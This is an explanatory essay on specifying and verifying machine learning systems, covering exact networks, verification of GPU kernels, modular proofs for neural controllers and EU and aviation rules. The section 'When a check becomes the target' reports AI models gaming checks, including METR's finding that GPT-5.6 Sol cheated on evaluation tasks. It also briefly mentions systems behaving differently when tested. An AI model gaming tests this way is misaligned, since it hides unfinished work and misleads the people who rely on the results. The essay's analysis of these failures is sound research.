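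They then tried to prove that each network was exact in 32-bit arithmetic. If the terms of a sum are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to at most 2^24, or about 16.8 million, the format stores every partial sum exactly, so the order of addition doesn't matter. The same reasoning works for multiples of a fixed binary fraction. If every sum in a network satisfies this condition, running the network on every possible input proves that it is exact. The checksum has 10^16 possible inputs, so for that network they instead tracked the 145 internal states it could reach.

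Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of 15 networks, one of them after a correction. That network gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. The language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, so the answer was off by one day for all 292,194 dates. The uncorrected network was wrong, not just less useful, because it broke a known rule, and anyone who knows the rule can work out the right constant.

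They also generated 30 new specifications and gave each to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. They certified 25 of the first attempts as exact. The other five computed taxes and came within 11 cents of the right amount at every whole dollar, though only in one fixed configuration.

These certificates hold only on stated domains. For example, a network for finding shortest paths is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and outputs 4,096 for anything longer, so it is correct only if the specification excludes longer paths.

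Nobody trained these networks, so someone who accepts the original argument can reply that they are not learned models. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks with the same architectures on examples of ten of the tasks, and Berner and colleagues trained a network to imitate a known formula. Those models are learned, and each has a complete specification that it may violate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do say that an ordinary program is simpler when the rule stands alone, which supports the view that people mostly use learning when they have no rule. Learned models therefore often lack a specification, but that is not what makes them learned.

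### Whether the loss and the dataset are a specification

Every learned model arguably has a specification in its loss function and dataset. Developers choose both before training, and the training code changes the model when it doesn't fit them. But there are several ways to read a loss function and dataset as a requirement.

Treated as a specification, the training examples might require only the listed output for each listed input. A lookup table would satisfy that, and any output would be allowed for every other input. Suppose a network that predicts the day of the week has a separate input for each century, and its training data contain no dates from the 1600s. The input for that century is always zero during training, so its weights never receive a gradient. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that more data from the other centuries cannot fix this. The dataset permits any calendar for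 the 1600s, while the written rule permits only one.

If the requirement is instead to reach the lowest possible loss, it applies mainly to the training code and may be impossible to satisfy. For example, no logistic model reaches the lowest possible loss on the OR data. If the requirement is a low average loss on future inputs, the dataset is only evidence of whether a model meets it, and may be unrepresentative.

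These readings also differ over what counts as a mistake. If the listed outputs define what is right, no label can be wrong. Yet Zhang and colleagues count biased labels and unrepresentative samples as bugs in the data, which makes sense only if the data are judged by some other standard. In the encyclopedia's account, that standard is the intention, which determines whether a specification is correct, just as the specification determines whether a program is correct.

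The loss function can be wrong too. Developers sometimes derive it from a written property, such as robustness. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the property used in training may differ from the one a verifier checks. They propose writing the property once and compiling it for both training and verification. Then the written property is the specification, and the loss is wrong if it expresses something else.

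A dataset can also be wrong as a whole even if each of its labels is right. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes a case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when researchers trained models to detect the disease in chest scans. For comparison, they used a common dataset of children's scans, and the models ended up distinguishing adults from children. Such a model could have a very low average error on held-out scans from the same two sources, because age predicts the label there just as well as the disease does.

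This is an error of conclusion, and comparing the model with its training labels could not reveal it. *Machine Learning with Requirements* argues for supplementing the data with written requirements and verifying that the model meets them. Nobody can define exactly how Covid-19 looks in a scan, but it is easy to write a requirement that the model also work on healthy adults and infected children.

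## Why passing one check does not mean passing the others

When a system has several written requirements, meeting one does not imply meeting the others, as eight very small programs show. A good result on one is still often reasonable evidence for the rest, since careful developers tend to do well on all of them.

### Eight programs for one target

Suppose the inputs are numbers x from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the right output for each is x itself. We require a mean error of at most 0.01, a function that never decreases as x grows, and a program that returns a defined number for every input.

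We start with four functions: x itself, x with a dip to 0 between 0.5 and 0.501, the constant 0, and 1 − x. We write two programs for each function. One computes it directly, and the other multiplies the result by

q(x) = (x − 0.5) / (x − 0.5).

On paper, this fraction cancels to 1 whenever x is not 0.5, so multiplying the function by it changes nothing at those inputs. We stipulate that the function also keeps its original value at 0.5. A computer also gets exactly 1 for every input except 0.5, where it divides zero by zero and gets NaN ("not a number"). Anything multiplied by NaN, even zero, is NaN.

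| Program | Mean error (limit 0.01) | Never decreases | Defined on every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0: passes | passes | passes |
| x with a dip | 0.0005: passes | fails | passes |
| 0 | 0.5: fails | passes | passes |
| 1 − x | 0.5: fails | fails | passes |
| x · q(x) | 0: passes | passes | fails |
| (x with a dip) · q(x) | 0.0005: passes | fails | fails |
| 0 · q(x) | 0.5: fails | passes | fails |
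| (1 − x) · q(x) | 0.5: fails | fails | fails |

The last column describes the program, and the two before it describe the mathematical function. Each of the three requirements can be met or not, and all eight combinations occur, so we can't work out one verdict from the other two.

A stricter limit on the mean error, if still above zero, would not change this, because a narrower dip would pass.

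Independent requirements can still strengthen each other. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the function never decreases. If its output is too high by h at some point, it must stay at least that high until x reaches that output, so the mean error is at least h²/2. The same bound holds if the output is too low by h. A mean error of 0.01 then rules out any error above √0.02, or about 0.14. The program with the dip has a mean error below 0.01, but it is wrong by 0.5 at x = 0.5.

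Some requirements imply others. A uniform error of at most 0.01 implies a mean error of at most 0.01, and functional correctness implies that the program does not crash. The requirements in the table are independent because they are different kinds of claim.

### Averages, inputs and executions

For a function f and the program P that computes it, the three claims are:

- the expected value of |f(x) − x| is at most 0.01;
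- for all inputs x ≤ x′, f(x) ≤ f(x′);
- every execution of P ends with a defined value.

| Requirement | Kind of claim | Effect of one bad case | Usual evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low average error | An expectation over inputs | Almost none | Random samples with known answers | Number of samples |
| Constraint | A statement about every input | Refutes it | A proof about the function | Computing time, because exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks |
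| No run-time faults | A statement about every execution | Refutes it | An analysis of the code | Undecidability, because no analyser can settle every program |

A tester who draws 3,000 random inputs has about a 95% chance of hitting the dip at least once. A few hits barely change the average error, so the program still passes that check. The tester will notice the violation only by also checking whether the output ever falls as the input rises.

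Random testing has almost no chance of finding the undefined value. Python's standard generator picks from 2^53 equally spaced numbers between 0 and 1, so the chance that a million draws include exactly 0.5 is about one in nine billion. A static analyser that uses interval arithmetic computes that x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, and so warns about the division. But it gives the same warning for x · q(x), which is otherwise correct, as for (1 − x) · q(x), which is wrong almost everywhere.

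More of one kind of evidence doesn't make up for a lack of another. A faster computer lets a verifier handle larger networks, but it doesn't supply labelled examples. Another million labelled messages would tighten the bound on a spam filter's risk but wouldn't shorten any proof about its function. Samples can't replace such a proof either, because Berner and colleagues showed that bounding the worst error from samples alone may take an astronomical number of them.

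The limits in the table are for the general case, and a tool for a narrower class of programs may avoid them. One example involves kernels, which are programs that run on a graphics processor, for example to multiply two matrices. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes Volta, a tool that checks whether two kernels compute the same result. No tool can answer this question for all programs. Volta is sound, and it is complete for a well-defined class of kernels that includes many useful ones.

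Goodfellow and Papernot also separate the choice between testing and verification from the choice of which inputs to cover. They regard statistical learning theory as the verification counterpart of measuring test error, because it provides a guarantee instead of an observation. But that guarantee usually applies only to inputs from the training distribution, so a developer can have a valid theorem about a model and still not know how it handles an attacker's inputs.

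*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, points out that a model may be robust but heavily biased. The bias can even cause the robustness. If a loan model scores every applicant from one district far below the approval threshold, no small change to any of their applications will alter the decision, so the model is locally robust for all of them.

### Could one logic state all three?

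A logician might reply that all three requirements are mathematical statements, so a sufficiently expressive logic could state them and a single verifier for that logic could check them.

*Outcome Logic* (Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva, 2023) extends Hoare's triples so that a postcondition describes a collection of outcomes instead of a single final state. In one example, a program requests memory and then writes the number 1 to it. If the request fails, the write crashes the program. A Hoare triple can specify that the program either succeeds or crashes, but the same triple would also hold for a program that never crashed. Outcome Logic adds a connective, written ⊕, for stating that both outcomes can occur.

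The same logic covers probabilities as well as normal endings and crashes, because the collection can also be a probability distribution. Zilberstein and colleagues use such distributions to reason about bugs in programs that make random choices. One could presumably also state the "probably approximately correct" guarantee this way, as a claim about the model that a training program returns.

For the eight programs, one logic is enough for the proofs as well. We stipulated both the right outputs and the distribution, so the mean error of the program with the dip is an integral that we can calculate without any samples:

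∫ x dx from 0.5 to 0.501 = 0.0005005.

Nobody can do this for a spam filter, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of future messages or for their correct labels. With a proof assistant, one can prove only that if the test messages are independent draws from the distribution D, then a bound computed from them will hold with probability at least 95%. No proof can establish whether next month's messages will also come from D, because that depends on what spammers do.

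Even the conditional statement takes several proofs. Workshop slides from NIST, the US standards institute, outline a project to verify a statistical test for fairness in the proof assistant HOL4. They list separate tasks for Hoeffding's inequality, the algorithm that computes the bound, and the code that implements the algorithm. All three use the same logic, but proving one does not prove the others. The proof for the code also has to account for floating-point arithmetic, which adds more error bounds.

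*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2026) combines the two kinds of guarantee. The method uses formal verification to prove that a training procedure is stable, meaning roughly that changing one training example changes the resulting model very little. The proof covers only the dataset at hand, which is not enough to bound the error on new data. Elmecker-Plakolm therefore had to prove a new concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far a random sample is likely to differ from the distribution it was drawn from. The resulting bounds are reportedly orders of magnitude tighter than those of other sound computational methods.

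TorchLean, a library that George and colleagues built for the proof assistant Lean, supports many kinds of claim in one environment. They used it to study a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier's outputs matched the labels people had supplied for 349 of 360 test images, and a checker in Lean verified inequalities that certify 318 as robust to small changes. Neither figure is a bound on the error rate for new digits. If the 360 images are independent draws from the distribution in use, the exact binomial method gives an upper bound of about 5% on this error rate, but Lean can't check that assumption.

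The best case for a single verifier is probably LARK, which checks kernels written by language models. A language model writes a proof that the kernel gives the same output as a reference program in PyTorch, and Lean checks the proof. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain in *LARK* that the same proof shows that the kernel finishes, reaches none of the faults in their model of the processor, and has no data races. A data race occurs when one thread writes to a memory cell that another thread is using and nothing fixes which goes first.

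This combines functional correctness with much of the no-crash guarantee, but only in exact arithmetic. LARK does not cover rounding or overflow, which Zhang, Nie and colleagues leave to an ordinary test on a graphics processor. The exponential of 89 is well defined in exact arithmetic, so a kernel that used the naive softmax formula could receive a certificate and still return NaN for the logits 89 and 0.

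The certificate also depends on assumptions that Lean cannot check, including that the processor model matches the real processor. It shows only that the kernel agrees with the reference, so if the reference is part of a spam filter with a high error rate, a certified kernel will reproduce the filter's errors.

LARK found a race that tests had missed. Zhang, Nie and colleagues tried it on ten kernels from widely used open-source software, most of them slightly simplified. It verified nine and rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel in which one thread reads a cell while another may be writing to it. The kernel discards the value it reads, so the race does not affect the output and no test of the output would reveal it. The kernel therefore meets the requirement on outputs but breaks the one on executions, though one could call the rejection too strict because the output is unaffected.

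### When a check becomes the target

We designed the programs in the table to fail some checks, but most real programs fail because of honest mistakes. The differences between requirements matter more when a person or training procedure searches for anything that passes one particular check.

Suppose a search tries many programs, of which 1% are right and 4% are wrong but pass a weak test. The test rejects nearly 96% of the wrong programs, but four out of five programs it accepts are still wrong.

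The proportion can get worse if a model then learns from the accepted programs. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, reports this in early experiments with small models. When a task was too hard, often the only attempts that earned a reward were those that passed the check without doing the work, so training reinforced them. Using a more capable model helped, but stronger models still sometimes avoided the part of the task worth improving, and the developers had to make the check stricter. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) warns of a similar drift towards programs that appear fast but achieve nothing useful.

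#### Kernels that pass a comparison on random inputs

Researchers usually judge such kernels by comparing their outputs with a reference. KernelBench, a common benchmark, runs each kernel on five random inputs of one fixed shape and accepts it if the outputs are close enough. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested this kind of check on 9 kernels with deliberate bugs and 15 correct ones. All 9 faulty kernels passed. A stricter check, with varied shapes, a more precise reference and a separate tolerance for each operation, rejected all 9 and accepted all 15 correct kernels.

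One of the bugs appears only with some input shapes. A softmax kernel processes each row in blocks and has to pad any row that doesn't fill its block. The padding should be minus infinity, which adds nothing to the softmax's sum, but the faulty kernel uses zeros, which do add to it. Its outputs are right for rows of 256 numbers, which need no padding, but wrong for rows of 3. The kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with randomly chosen shapes and none of 10 with regular ones.

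Sarkar planted these bugs, so the results do not show how often language models make such mistakes. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, studied 2,638 machine-written kernels from the public training data for *Dr. Kernel*. The *Dr. Kernel* developers' pipeline had apparently accepted all of them, but the data do not record correctness separately, so the evidence of acceptance is a recorded speed-up. Shah and Shrestha tested each kernel on extreme values, other shapes, other number formats and repeated runs.

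| Test | Kernels that failed, of 2,638 |
|---|---|
| KernelBench's standard check | 166 (6.3%) |
| At least one of the stricter tests | 1,639 (62.1%) |
| A test in which no choice of tolerance matters | 1,043 (39.5%) |

The standard check accepted 1,487 kernels that the stricter tests rejected, and only 14 kernels went the other way.

Of these 1,043 kernels, 868 failed because they returned an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN or infinity. Without that test, the figure drops from 39.5% to 8.7%. A user whose data never contain such values may not mind, and these kernels would even do better than the reference on a check that looked only for undefined outputs. Shah and Shrestha count them as wrong because each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch module, and because hiding a NaN also hides the mistake that produced it.

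The broader figure depends less on that test, falling from 62.1% to 42.9% without it. Shah and Shrestha traced 31 disputed kernels by hand and found 16 plainly broken, 8 whose verdict depended on the tolerance, and 7 outside the audit's scope. In a second collection, from Sakana AI, they set aside failures due to number formats and found faults in 43 of 213 kernels. Most of those 43 worked only for certain shapes, and only one failed the basic test of output values. The gap varies a lot between collections, but in both, the original check had accepted kernels that break other reasonable requirements.

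#### One set of test runs, three time horizons

The same problem affects measurements of what AI models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids.

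METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success raises the estimate to over 270 hours. Discarding the affected attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, but this isn't a neutral compromise because it leaves no data for several informative long tasks.

All three calculations use the same model behaviour. Their results differ because the model often passed a task's tests without doing the task within the rules. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

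#### Broken tasks in a coding benchmark

The same check can also accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark in which a model changes an existing program and hidden tests decide whether the change works. OpenAI recommended it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) because models had increasingly seen the older benchmark's problems during training. Over eight months that began before this recommendation, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

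In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken. Both reviews covered only these 286 tasks, so they could not find problems in the rest.

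Some of the tests check for details that aren't in the instructions, so they fail work that follows the instructions. Others check too little and pass incomplete work. Programmers on real software projects wrote the tests to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution.

A commenter quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* independently audited the whole set and estimated that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is higher but not directly comparable, because it also includes tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

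The audit makes the top score hard to interpret. A score of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If the engineers' count of 249 is right, it passed at least 105. On some of these, the model may have done good work and happened to match the unstated details, or remembered them from training. On others, it may have left the work unfinished and passed because the tests didn't check for the missing part. All of these count as successes, so we can't tell from the score how much of the rise since the benchmark's release reflects better programming.

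## How several checks are combined

No single verifier covers average error, constraints and run-time faults, so people who need all three must combine several results. *Formal Methods for Statistical Software* (Black, 2019), a report for the US standards institute NIST, lists four sources of confidence in a statistical result: good data; a suitable algorithm and careful programming, backed by proofs; testing and static analysis of the finished program; and checks on the result itself.

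Two results can be combined only if one establishes what the other assumes, so collecting evidence of each kind is not enough. For example, a proof about a network may concern numbers between −1 and 1, while the people in the car care about distances in metres.

### A braking car in three lemmas

Komendantskaya describes a scheme for joining proofs about a program that contains a neural network. The network f works on scaled numbers. An input conversion e turns measurements into such numbers, and an output conversion u turns the network's answer back into a physical quantity. The rest of the program, s, uses the result. The proof has three lemmas:

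| Subject | Lemma | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| The network f | f has the network property | For certain scaled inputs, the scaled output is high enough |
| The network with its conversions | Any network with the network property has the solution property once e and u are added | If the gap is long enough, the car brakes hard enough |
| The whole program | Any component with the solution property makes the program safe | The car never hits the one in front |

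Only the lemma about f depends on the trained weights. If the developers retrain the network, they have to prove that lemma again, but they can keep the other two.

In Komendantskaya's example, a car with a neural controller follows another car that moves at constant speed. Let p be the gap in metres, c the closing speed, which is positive when the gap is shrinking, and b the braking rate, which is positive when the rear car is slowing down. (Komendantskaya instead uses the rate of change of the gap, which is −c, and an acceleration equal to −b.)

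If the closing speed is 20 m/s and the car brakes at 5 m/s², the closing speed reaches zero after 4 seconds. It averages 10 m/s over that time, so the gap shrinks by 40 metres. For closing speed c and braking rate b, the car needs c²/(2b) metres, which here is 400/10 = 40. A car that starts braking 45 metres behind the one in front ends up 5 metres behind it.

The solution property is that the controller brakes at 5 m/s² or more whenever p > c²/10. This prevents a collision because the margin p − c²/10 never shrinks while the cars are closing. The gap p falls at the rate c, and c²/10 falls at the rate c·b/5, which is at least c when the braking b is at least 5 m/s². Since the margin starts above zero, both it and the gap stay above zero.

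Suppose the program converts gaps of 0–200 metres, closing speeds of 0–40 m/s and braking rates of 0–10 m/s² to the range −1 to 1. Then 40 metres becomes −0.6, while 20 m/s and 5 m/s² both become 0. At a scaled speed of 0, the network must return at least 0 whenever the scaled gap is above −0.6. A network verifier can check this condition, and the matching one for every other speed, without any information about cars.

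Suppose the program scales gaps as if they ranged from 0 to 400 metres. A gap of 45 metres then reaches the network as −0.775, outside the region the proof covers, so the network's output could be anything. The theorems about the network and the moving cars are both still true, but the car may crash. The lemma about the conversions would have exposed the mistake.

This proof establishes only that the car is safe. The requirement makes the car brake even when the gap is a kilometre, and a controller that always brakes would satisfy it. The developers would need another measure, such as average journey time, to find out whether the car is useful for travel.

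### What Vehicle and CAISAR automate

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to prove the lemma about the conversions. Proof assistants can handle the surrounding program but not a large network, and network verifiers have the opposite problem. Developers therefore usually write the same requirement three times, for training, the verifier and the proof assistant, and judge informally whether the versions agree.

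With the Vehicle language, a developer writes a requirement once, in physical units, together with the unit conversions. The compiler turns it into a loss function for training, queries for the verifier Marabou and code for the proof assistant Agda.

Daggitt and colleagues tested Vehicle on a simulated car in a cross-wind. The road is 6 metres wide. At each step the wind speed changes by at most 1 and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The controller receives the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in sideways velocity.

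A controller that returned exactly y − 2x would cancel out the car's old position and velocity. The car's next position would then depend only on the sensor errors, which contribute at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the change in the wind, which contributes at most 1. The car can be up to 3 metres from the centre of the road, which leaves a margin of 1.25. The network's output must therefore stay within 1.25 of y − 2x whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre.

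The network receives each reading as (x + 4)/8, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. Vehicle converts the range and sends Marabou two queries, one for each direction in which the output could stray too far. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres; if not, Agda combines the result with a proof, by induction over the steps, that the car stays on the road. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if somebody later retrains the network.

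The user still has to find the solution property, write the conversions and prove the lemma about the program. In this example, someone had to work out that 1.25 was the right limit. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so Vehicle would reject the braking condition above, which contains c². The user could instead require the car to brake whenever p > 4c − 40. This covers every case that the original condition covers, because c²/10 − (4c − 40) = (c − 20)²/10, which is never negative. Vehicle can't find such a replacement by itself.

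Some links also remain unproved. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the loss function and the verifier queries express the same property, but they did not prove that the translation to Agda is correct. Agda relies on Vehicle's result for the network without checking it, and Vehicle treats the network's numbers as real numbers. Daggitt and colleagues believe theirs is the first modular proof of a complete program of this kind to use both a network verifier and a proof assistant. They call the example a toy, and the formula y − 2x would steer the car without a network.

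*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that handles the conversions differently. CAISAR adds the scaling arithmetic to the network as extra operations, so the verifier works directly with physical quantities. It can translate one specification for nine verification tools. It also lets users state requirements about several networks, for example that two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.125. The user still has to write the specification and the scaling.

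The extra operations make verification harder. Alberti and colleagues tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The verifier PyRAT proved six of them within the time limit when the networks were in their usual scaled form. With the scaling inside the network, it proved two and timed out on the other eight.

Another tool, the Python version of Marabou, reported counterexamples to three of the properties written in physical units, although the original specification has no counterexamples. Differences in number precision may have contributed to its errors. A third tool, nnenum, gave the same answers for both forms except where it crashed. Sending one specification to several tools at least reveals such disagreements. Every tool ran out of time on the requirement that two networks nearly agree, so CAISAR can express more than today's verifiers can prove.

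### Statistical claims as theorems about programs

The lemmas about the car hold for every input in their domain. A proof assistant can also prove claims about averages and probabilities if someone states them as properties of a program.

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* describes Certigrad, which Selsam, Liang and Dill built in the proof assistant Lean in 2017. Certigrad trains models whose computations include random steps, so each run gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient. Their main theorem is that these estimates are unbiased, so their expected value is the true gradient. An ordinary test would have to average many runs to detect a small bias.

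A smaller example from the same work shows how a proof exposes a bug. The softplus function is log(1 + e^x). A programmer writes 1/(1 + e^x) for its gradient and asks Lean to prove it. Lean reduces the claim to

1/(1 + e^x) = e^x/(1 + e^x),

which is false, and the right-hand side is the formula the programmer needed. A test at x = 0 would have missed the mistake, because both sides are ½ there. At x = 2 they are about 0.12 and 0.88.

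While proving the main theorem, Selsam, Liang and Dill found two errors in their own code and several conditions missing from their specification. They assumed standard mathematical facts as axioms instead of building the mathematics from first principles. This saves work, but one false axiom can make every theorem provable. For example, assuming that x/x = 1 without requiring x to be nonzero leads to a proof that 0 = 1. Their early axioms left out some conditions on integrals. When they added these conditions later, the theorem needed two more assumptions, but the code did not change.

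Certigrad trained a small image model as well as TensorFlow did and took 7% longer. The theorem that its gradient estimates are unbiased is about real numbers, but the program uses floating-point numbers and an unverified library for matrix operations. Unbiased estimates also don't guarantee a good model, because they may be very noisy or the data may be poor.

In 2019, Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to prove a different kind of theorem, which bounds the difference between a trained model's measured error and its risk. They applied the bounds to small networks trained in TensorFlow to recognise handwritten characters. The networks' weights have a limited number of bits, so there are finitely many possible networks, and the proof can add up their failure probabilities as in the blacklist example. Daggitt and colleagues cite this work among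 the largest network proofs done entirely inside a proof assistant, which cover at most a few hundred neurons.

In 2025, Sho Sonoda and colleagues used Lean to prove a bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, so the bound can apply to infinite classes too.

Such proofs can also show that a training program fails its specification. Zilberstein and colleagues use Outcome Logic to analyse a program that learns a threshold t between 0 and 1, where numbers up to t are labelled "positive". The program draws random numbers with their labels and returns the largest one labelled "positive". Its error is the distance from that number to t.

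The error exceeds ε if no sample falls within ε of the threshold on the positive side. The probability that all N samples miss that stretch is (1 − ε)^N, the same formula as for a held-out test that finds no errors. For ε = 1% and N = 100, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the specification allows an error above 1% only 10% of the time, the program is incorrect even though it has no bug. Increasing the number of samples to 230 fixes this, since 0.99^230 is just under 10%.

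### When another component changes the inputs

Programmers build large systems by relying on guarantees about each component. If a sorting routine is guaranteed to sort any list, a programmer can use it on lists that its author never imagined. In a conference talk, *Two big challenges in machine learning*, Bottou (2015) argued that trained models offer only "weak contracts". An image recogniser may be guaranteed to have an error rate below 1%, but only on a particular test set, so it may return nonsense on different images without violating the guarantee.

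The three-lemma scheme avoids this problem because its lemmas hold for every input in the stated domain, however often each one occurs. A bound on average error can weaken when another part of the system changes. If the change makes no input more than three times as likely as before, a 1% error rate can rise to at most 3%. If the change produces inputs that never occurred in testing, the error rate could rise as high as 100%.

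The change may come from a colleague who has done nothing wrong. In one of Bottou's examples, one team chooses which items a website recommends, and includes a few random ones to discover new items that people like. Another team chooses fonts. Its model learns that people seldom click on the random items, so it prints them smaller, and people click on them even less. The first team concludes that there is little left to discover and shows fewer random items. Both models work as intended, but the data the first team uses to judge its model no longer show what people would like.

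A model can also distort its own training data. Bottou describes a website that assumes the chance of a click is a position effect multiplied by the item's appeal. Suppose the true position effects on one kind of page are 0.8 for the top place and 0.2 for the second, but the website uses averages over all pages, 0.7 and 0.3. An item with an appeal of 0.10 is in the top place, and a better item, with an appeal of 0.12, is in second place.

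The top item gets clicks 0.8 × 0.10 = 8% of the time, so the website estimates its appeal as 0.08/0.7, or about 0.11. The better item gets clicks 2.4% of the time, so its estimated appeal is 0.024/0.3 = 0.08. The website therefore keeps the worse item on top, and more data of the same kind will not correct the mistake.

On another kind of page, with true effects of 0.6 and 0.4, the same procedure underestimates whichever item is on top, so the two items keep swapping places. The assumption about clicks is only slightly wrong, but the website acts on its estimates and then updates them from the results.

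Monitoring can detect some of these changes, and developers can retrain the model on new data. Bottou warned that retraining may not help. In the click example, the website's regular retraining sustains the error.

### Answers that come with a proof

Another way to protect a system from changes in its inputs is to check each answer as it arrives. Computing an answer twice can reveal a problem without showing which result, if either, is right. For example, Black gives a long list of numbers whose sum is about 53,195. Because of rounding, a simple command in R returned 38,581 and one in Python returned 0.

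Some answers can come with evidence that is easy to check. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed training a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed checking program that it is right. They trained a transformer to do this for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the numbers are 84 and 60 and the answer is 12. The model can also supply the multipliers −2 and 3, since

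−2 × 84 + 3 × 60 = 12.

The checker confirms this equation and that 12 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 60 must also divide the left-hand side, and hence 12, so no common divisor can be larger than 12. The checker needs no information about the model.

A model that must prove its answers to a checker combines two kinds of guarantee. The model's guarantee is an average one, since it gives a right answer with a valid proof for most inputs from some distribution. The checker's guarantee is that it rejects wrong answers for every input and every model. In more general versions, where the checker can send the model random questions, a wrong answer has a small chance of passing. If another component changes the inputs, the model may fail to produce a valid proof more often, but the answers that pass the check are still right. The user needs a fallback for inputs where no answer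 passes.

The method requires a checker, which in turn requires a specification of what makes an answer right. It therefore suits arithmetic, scheduling and program code much better than recognizing dogs in photographs. A short conventional program can already compute the greatest common divisor and the multipliers, so the approach would be more valuable for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

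### What aviation guidance and EU law ask for

Most systems don't have such a checker, so regulators ask for several kinds of evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists pilots and other staff or works in a team with them. Applicants define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They verify the trained model and convert it into the version that will run on the aircraft. They then verify that version too, because the conversion may change the number format or the order of operations.

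Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, set up a joint group in 2019 to write a process standard for such systems, ARP6983/ED-324. Its drafts also separate designing and training a model from implementing it in software or hardware. For the implementation, developers follow existing aviation standards.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems in many fields and is much less detailed. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life.

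| Type of evidence | EASA's guidance | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Evidence that test performance will carry over to new data from the defined conditions | Accuracy levels and metrics, which the provider declares in the instructions |
| Constraints | Analysis of the model's stability and robustness | Measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes |
| The running program | Verification of the deployed version, along with ordinary software assurance | Resilience to errors and faults, for example through backup systems |

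Neither document requires a mathematical proof that a network obeys a constraint. Article 15 uses "robustness" mainly to mean resilience to faults and inconsistencies, and covers deliberately misleading inputs under cybersecurity. A provider could not show compliance with the whole article by proving local robustness.

Article 15 also addresses Bottou's problem. It mentions errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, but gives no method for measuring that risk.

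The EU has postponed these duties. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, which remain under aviation law.

### Between the specification and the world

The most ambitious plan for combining checks is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) and which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

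The braking example has the same structure on a small scale. Its world model is the pair of equations for the gap and the closing speed, and its safety specification is that the gap never reaches zero.

The case for this approach is that tests may miss rare failures, especially if a capable system behaves differently when it is being tested. A proof covers every case in the world model. It also puts the assumptions in writing, so people who know the subject can dispute them without understanding the network.

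In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, argued that verifying a system against a world model moves the problem instead of solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough and that the verifier is sound. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

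He also considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large for verifiers to handle usefully. The VNN-COMP results support him, since even VGG16 is many times smaller. But he goes too far when he claims that conclusions about real numbers are "completely irrelevant" to programs that use floating-point numbers, because a proof with a large enough margin also covers the rounded computation.

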